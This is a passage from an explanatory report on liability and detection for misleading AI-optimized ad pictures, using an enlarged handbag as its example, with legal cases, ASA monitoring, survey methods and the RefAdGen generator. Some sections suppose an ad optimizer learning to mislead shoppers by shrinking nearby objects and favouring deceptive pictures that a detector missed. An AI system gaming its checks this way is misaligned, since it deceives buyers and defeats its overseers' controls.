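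The agency's position depends mainly on the default setting. If it knew that the platform's tool altered pictures and left it on, it arguably should have checked the results. If the platform had switched the tool back on without telling anyone, as some agencies say Meta did, the agency would have a good defence in the United States. In the EU, the same facts might only reduce a fine.

The platform is more exposed to liability once shoppers or the seller report that a picture is wrong. It may not have known before, but after the report it has both the knowledge and the control that the *LeadClick* test requires.

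### Who pays in the end?

Platforms' terms often require advertisers to indemnify the platform, which means covering its losses from claims that arise from their ads. These terms determine which of the two companies bears the cost, but they don't bind the buyer or the FTC, because neither agreed to them.

Suppose a court orders the platform to pay 200 buyers $30 each. The platform pays the $6,000 and then asks the seller to reimburse it. If her business has closed, the platform bears the loss, and the buyers still keep their refunds. If she can pay, the platform ends up paying nothing, even though its software enlarged the bag. She could argue that the indemnity doesn't cover changes made by the platform, or that enforcing it would be unfair, but a small seller is unlikely to spend more on a lawyer than the claim is worth.

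Some AI companies, in turn, indemnify their business customers, promising to defend them against copyright claims over generated pictures, but these promises generally don't cover misleading advertising. The EU's Sale of Goods Directive lets a seller who has compensated a buyer recover the cost from whoever caused the problem earlier in the chain of sales. An ad platform probably isn't part of that chain, because it never sold the product.

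### Who should be liable?

It makes sense to hold the seller liable because she knows how big the bag is, profits from the sale, and is the person buyers know to contact. If platforms were liable for every picture, they might reject honest ads or stop offering cheap tools to small businesses. Goldman makes a similar argument in *Scammy Ad Lawsuits Keep Vexing the Courts*, about a June 2026 ruling that revived a suit by the politician Mike Huckabee over fake endorsements. The appeals court thought a link to a bogus Fox News page had helped put Meta on notice. Goldman warns that self-service advertising may not survive if platforms have to verify things outside the ad itself.

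This argument is convincing for pictures that sellers upload but much weaker for pictures that the platform's own software altered, because the platform has the original photo and knows what the software did to it.

Whoever controls the optimizer can often prevent misleading pictures at a lower cost than sellers can. Suppose 10,000 sellers would each spend $20 worth of time a month checking generated pictures, or $200,000 in total. The platform could instead spend $50,000 a month on software that compares each picture with the original photo and the stated dimensions. If misleading pictures cost shoppers $300,000 a month, either check is worthwhile, but the platform's is cheaper. If every seller indemnified the platform, it would have much less reason to pay for the software.

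Judge Ryan Nelson, who wrote the *Calise* opinion, argued in a separate opinion that protecting a company that profits from unlawful content encourages "willful blindness". He was writing about fraudulent ads, but a platform paid by the click has a similar incentive to keep showing the enlarged bag.

The platform depends on the seller for the bag's dimensions. If only the platform were liable, the seller could leave them out or exaggerate them with no penalty. She would also have less reason to withdraw the picture when customers started returning the bags.

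Shared liability gives each party a reason to use the information it has. Buyers could claim from either the seller or the platform, and the two could then divide the cost according to who controlled the picture. But they may spend more on arguing about the division than the bags are worth, so a simple default rule would help. If the platform altered the picture without showing it to the seller, the platform should reimburse her, and its terms shouldn't be able to override that. If she previewed and approved the enlarged bag, she should bear the cost.

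## How can misleading pictures be found among thousands and prevented?

Regulators can find misleading pictures by searching ad archives, buying the products and reading sellers' test records. Sellers and platforms can prevent many of them by limiting what an optimizer may show. Both approaches depend on facts that the picture alone doesn't supply, such as the handbag's real width of 30 cm.

### Why complaints miss short-lived ads

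A regulator that relies on complaints needs enough people to see the same ad, notice the problem and report it. Suppose one in 50,000 viewers complains about a misleading picture of the bag. If a million people see one picture, the regulator gets about 20 complaints. If an optimizer spreads those million views evenly over 400 variants, most of the 20 complaints will be about different pictures, and the regulator may never connect them.

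Complaints also arrive late. A buyer learns the bag's size when the parcel comes, perhaps two weeks after she saw the ad. By then the optimizer may have dropped that variant, and she can't easily find it again in her feed. The ASA ruled on the robot puppy about two months after the ad appeared, and an optimizer could replace every picture in a campaign several times in that time.

The ASA now puts more of its regulatory resources into looking for problems itself than into handling complaints. In 2012, 67% went to complaints and 5% to its own searches. By the end of 2025, 38% went to complaints and 45% to its own searches, according to ASA and CAP's *Annual Report 2025*.

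### Where investigators can look

Public archives preserve ads that shoppers can no longer find. Article 39 of the DSA requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to keep a searchable repository of the ads they carry. Each entry must include the ad's content, the advertiser, the dates, the main targeting criteria and the number of people reached in each member state. It must stay up for a year after the ad last ran.

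Before measuring the bag, an investigator could collect every ad for it and compare the pictures. If the bag looks four coffee cups wide in some pictures and six in others, some of them are probably wrong.

The repositories cover only paid ads, so they omit the ordinary pictures in a shop's listings, and the DSA doesn't require them to include data on clicks or returns. Platforms also don't always comply. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly because its repository lacked information such as the content of ads and who had paid for them. The United States has no equivalent law, and Meta's library has generally shown ordinary American ads only while they are running.

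The ASA's software collects paid ads from social media, search engines and websites, along with influencers' posts, and AI models flag those that may break a rule, according to the ASA's *Active Ad Monitoring system*. Experts then review the flagged ads and decide what to do. The system processed 59.6 million ads in 2025, about twice as many as in 2024. It led to 68 formal rulings, or 23% of all those the ASA published, according to The Media Leader's *ASA’s AI monitoring system processed twice as many ads last year*.

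Advertisers amended or removed 22,383 ads in 2025 as a result of the ASA's work, and all but 399 were for prescription-only medicines, according to the ASA's *2025 objectives and KPIs*. British rules forbid advertising these medicines to the public, so the software only has to recognize that an ad is for one. In one banned ad, part of an injection pen and mentions of a "once-a-week" treatment and a discount were enough to identify the product as a prescription-only medicine.

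The ASA has also tested AI models that judge both words and images. Its *Pulse report alcohol advertising* describes a trial on nearly 6,000 ads, about 96% of which appeared to follow the alcohol rules. The enlarged bag is harder to detect because nothing in the picture shows the bag's true width.

False alarms would be a problem too. Suppose 1% of a million ad pictures exaggerate a product's size, and software flags 90% of those but also 5% of the accurate ones. Reviewers would then have to check 9,000 misleading pictures and 49,500 accurate ones, so about 85% of their checks would be false alarms.

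EU rules on cross-border enforcement let consumer authorities buy goods under a cover identity and inspect or test them. They can then compare the product with the pictures that advertise it. If a seller uses 4,000 pictures to advertise a bag, one purchased bag is enough to check them all, as long as all buyers get the same bag. The authority can also check a random sample instead of every picture. If 5% of the pictures mislead, a sample of 59 has a 95% chance of including at least one that does.

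The advertiser's experiment logs can show when a misleading picture first ran, which groups saw it, and when the optimizer began showing it more often. The FTC can demand such records during an investigation, and European authorities have similar powers in cross-border cases, but neither can obtain records that the seller or platform didn't keep.

### How a survey shows that a picture misleads

Even after someone finds the picture and measures the bag, the seller can argue that shoppers weren't fooled. In American false advertising suits, the usual response to that argument is a survey with a control group.

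Researchers recruit people who might buy such a bag and randomly assign them to two groups. The test group sees the disputed ad, and the control group sees the same ad with only the disputed feature corrected, in this case with a cup of normal size. Everyone then answers the same questions, preferably starting with an open one such as "How wide do you think this bag is?" A question like "Does this bag look big enough for a laptop?" would suggest an answer, and a court might disregard the responses.

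Suppose each group has 200 people, and any answer above 40 cm counts as a misjudgment. In the test group, 62 people (31%) misjudge the bag. So do 18 people (9%) in the control group, perhaps because they guess carelessly or assume that all shoulder bags are large. The small cup can't have caused those errors, so the researchers subtract them:

Net rate = 31% − 9% = 22%

With groups of this size, the margin of error is about 7.5 percentage points, so the true figure is probably between 14% and 30%.

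The choice of control image can decide the case. If the control group saw the bag on a plain white sheet, the seller could argue that the café or the lighting, rather than the undersized cup, caused the difference. If the control group saw a cup that was still slightly too small, that picture would also mislead some people, and subtracting its results would understate the deception.

American courts have often accepted a rate of about 20%, but this isn't a fixed threshold. In *Novartis v. Johnson & Johnson-Merck* (2002), a dispute over the name of a heartburn medicine, a federal appeals court accepted 15%. In 1994 the same court had found 7.5% too low in another antacid case. Older surveys didn't always subtract the control group's result, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. A net 22% would probably be enough for a rival bag maker, though the seller's expert would point out that the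 true rate might be as low as 14%.

A survey like this tests one picture, and testing 4,000 variants with 200 people each would take 800,000 participants. A design needing fewer participants would show each person in the test group one variant, drawn at random in proportion to how often the optimizer had used it. The net rate would then describe the whole campaign, but it could hide a highly misleading variant. If one variant received 10% of the impressions and misled 60% of the people who saw it, while the others misled nobody, the campaign's net rate would be only 6%. Willis proposes asking actual buyers what they believed, which would avoid reconstructing the ads but leave out shoppers who clicked and didn't buy.

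### Generating a scene without changing the product

Better image generators can prevent some errors before an optimizer chooses among the images. *RefAdGen* (Chen and Yang, 2026) describes a system that puts a product from a photo into a new scene, sometimes at a slightly different angle, without separate training for each product.

Chen and Yang started with more than 400,000 images from online shops and brand websites and kept 100,000. AI models cut the product out of each image and described the scene, so each training example had a product, a scene and a finished ad that combined them. A system trained only on these examples might learn to paste the cut-out back where it came from, so the researchers made five altered versions of each product image. Some showed the product from a nearby angle, and others had noise, shadows or small distortions like those in a hurried phone photo.

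The generator has two linked neural networks. One extracts features such as the texture and logo from the product photo. The other creates the scene, using a mask to place the product. At each level of the second network, a module combines two sources of information:

Output = attention within the scene + λ × attention to the product photo

Attention is a calculation in which each part of the picture uses information from the parts most relevant to it. λ sets how much weight the product photo gets. Results were good at any λ of 0.7 or more, and Chen and Yang used 1.

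The RefAdGen paper compares its system with four earlier methods built on the same base model, Stable Diffusion 1.5. One of its fidelity measures, MP-LPIPS, compares small patches around matching points in two pictures, and a lower score means a closer match. RefAdGen scored 0.261, against 0.338 for the best of the other methods. Its score worsened to 0.364 without the mask and to 0.301 without the altered training images. The comparison left out newer image models, so it is stronger evidence for the design than for RefAdGen being the most faithful system available.

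These measures are weak evidence of whether an ad misleads. Every patch of the bag can match while an undersized cup beside it misleads shoppers about its size, an extra purse about what comes with it, or a rainy street about how it performs. For used or handmade goods, a system trained to ignore shadows and small distortions as accidents of photography might also smooth away a real dent.

The study's 30 volunteers chose the best image for realism and beauty, and they did not compare the pictures with the products either. They picked RefAdGen's image 38.7% of the time, against 28.4% for the runner-up. They also took 90.7% of RefAdGen's images for real photographs, which would make any remaining error harder for a shopper to suspect.

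Chen and Yang next want to build a system that optimizes its output directly for business results such as conversion rates. Without a limit on deception, such a system could learn to shrink the cup so that the bag looks larger, even while it reproduces the bag's clasp perfectly.

### Giving the optimizer a limit

Engineers could write that limit into the optimizer's goal. For each variant v, let p(v) be its share of impressions, C(v) its expected click-through rate, and M(v) the net share of viewers it misleads about something material. With a cap of m, the optimizer would have to

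maximize Σ p(v) C(v), subject to M(v) ≤ m for every variant it shows.

The sum is the click-through rate of the whole campaign. M(v) is a net rate, like the one from the survey, because some people misjudge the bag even in an accurate picture.

The cap has to apply to each variant separately. A 5% cap on the campaign's average could allow the optimizer to give a tenth of its impressions to a picture that misleads half its viewers. If the software targets groups, the cap should also apply within each group. Otherwise, a picture shown mostly to careful shoppers could comply even if it misled many of the other people who saw it.

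Another option is to subtract a penalty from a picture's click-through rate for misleading people, but enough extra clicks could then outweigh the deception. In the earlier example, the exaggerated picture's click-through rate was 0.6 points higher than the accurate one's. If it misled a net 22% of viewers, it would still score higher unless the penalty was at least 0.027 points for every 1% of viewers misled. A 5% cap on viewers misled would exclude it however many clicks it got.

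A 5% cap would be an engineering choice, since neither American nor EU law sets a percentage below which a picture is lawful. Verifying it could be expensive. If 9% of people misjudge the bag even in an accurate picture, about 400 people would have to see each new variant, and another 400 the control, to give a harmless variant a good chance of passing. At $2 a person, that is $800 per variant, plus the cost of the control group. Only large advertisers and platforms could afford this, and only for the pictures they show most.

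Simpler checks could handle the rest. Software can estimate the bag's width from nearby objects and compare it with the width in the listing, or compare the number of items in the picture with the number in the package. A platform could also use survey answers about a few hundred pictures to train a model that predicts M for new ones, much as engineers already train reward models on clicks.

The optimizer would then tend to pick misleading pictures that the model missed. Suppose 100 of 1,000 candidate pictures exaggerate the bag's size and the check removes 90 of them. The ten that remain are about 1% of the remaining candidates, but if shoppers click more on pictures that make the bag look bigger, each of the ten is more likely to win than any of the others. The winning picture therefore needs a second check by a different method, preferably by a person who has the bag or its measurements.

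### Returns, reviewers and records

A seller can find misleading pictures that passed the checks by recording why buyers return the bag. Suppose 1% of buyers normally return it as "smaller than expected", but 12% of those who saw the exaggerated picture do. The chance of three or more such returns in 30 sales is about 0.3% at the normal rate and about 70% at the higher rate. The seller could therefore pause any picture that leads to three such returns within 30 sales and compare it with the bag.

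In the earlier example, the exaggerated picture needed about 23,000 impressions to make 30 sales, so this warning comes after many shoppers have seen the picture. The warning also works only if the shop's system links each order to the picture the buyer clicked on. With hundreds of variants, few would reach 30 sales, so the seller would have to combine results for variants that share a feature, such as the same small cup. Complaints, reviews and questions like "Does a laptop fit?" can also help identify misleading pictures, and questions can arrive before anyone buys.

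Human reviewers are most useful when they have the right information and a short list to check. A designer who sees only the picture can judge whether it looks natural, but a warehouse worker with the bag and a tape measure can check that the picture matches the product. The seller can also prevent some misleading pictures before the test starts, for example by telling the software that every scene must show one bag, no other goods for sale and no water.

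A useful record would include the original photo, the prompt, and every variant that ran, with its dates, audience, clicks, returns, and the name of whoever approved it. Storing 4,000 one-megabyte pictures takes only four gigabytes, so space is not an obstacle. The seller may worry more that the record will help someone sue her, but it can also help her defence by showing, for example, that she withdrew a picture on the day of its third return. In the *Forrest* case, missing data hurt Meta's defence.

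### Should the law require fairness by design?

BEUC wants EU law to require businesses to prevent unfair practices when they design their services. Its proposed duty of "fairness by design and by default" could include behavioural testing to make sure online interfaces don't mislead people. The duty would also cover outside suppliers, because they often build those interfaces. DSA Observatory's *Policy Brief DFA* (2026) proposes a similar standard of "digital professional diligence", which a business would breach by exploiting consumers' weaker position online.

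For product pictures, BEUC's version would mean testing the optimizer's output, and possibly its goal, before any shopper complained. Existing law doesn't clearly require that.

BEUC's proposals on proof would help buyers more directly. Once a consumer presents signs of an unfair practice, the business would have to show that it complied with the law. A buyer could send a screenshot of the ad and a photo of her bag beside a ruler, and the seller would have to produce records. BEUC also wants a final decision against a practice to prevent any business from arguing in later cases in that country that the same practice is fair. This would do less against an optimizer, because each new variant differs slightly from the picture the court ruled against.

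The European Commission's list of new rules in the Digital Fairness Act doesn't include a general duty of this kind. The closest model may be the proposal's Article 11(6). According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, it would require brands to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that the influencers they use follow the rules. The same duty for image tools would give sellers a reason to choose tools that let them preview the output and block changes to the product.

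Business groups object mainly to the cost and the overlap with other laws. SMEunited, which represents small firms, argued in November 2026 that overlapping requirements create legal uncertainty and compliance costs. EPICENTER's *Digital Fairness Without Red Tape* warns that such burdens hurt small companies most and could favour large incumbents. This is a fair objection to compulsory surveys, since the $800 test would cost 0.08% of a million-dollar campaign's budget but 80% of a $1,000 one. The objection is much weaker against measuring a bag and checking the few pictures that most shoppers see, so any duty should grow with the number of people an ad reaches.

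Peters warns that the Digital Fairness Act's wider definition of vulnerable consumers could harm privacy by pushing companies to monitor people to work out who is vulnerable. Testing whether software steers misleading pictures toward impulsive buyers would need data about those buyers. But comparing a picture with the product needs no personal data, and if every variant is accurate, it matters much less who saw which one.

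The retail trade associations Ecommerce Europe, EuroCommerce and Independent Retail Europe want lawmakers to focus on enforcement and real gaps in the law, and to avoid new burdens on compliant businesses. Enforcing existing rules first makes sense where authorities can see the practice. But authorities often can't see personalized pictures, so a duty to keep records would make the existing rules easier to enforce.

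The evidence for a broader duty is weaker. DIGITALEUROPE's *DFA Industry Joint Letter March 2026* (2026) says the Commission's Regulatory Scrutiny Board found the evidence for the reform insufficiently robust, though the opinion it cites dates from October 2024, two years before the Commission published its proposal and impact assessment. BEUC cites the Commission's 2024 estimate that unfair online practices cost consumers at least €7.9 billion a year, but that estimate doesn't separate out product pictures. This favours starting with a narrow duty for large advertisers and platforms to keep the variants and their results, and to compare the most-shown pictures with the product. Regulators could then use the records to decide whether compulsory behavioural testing is worth its cost.
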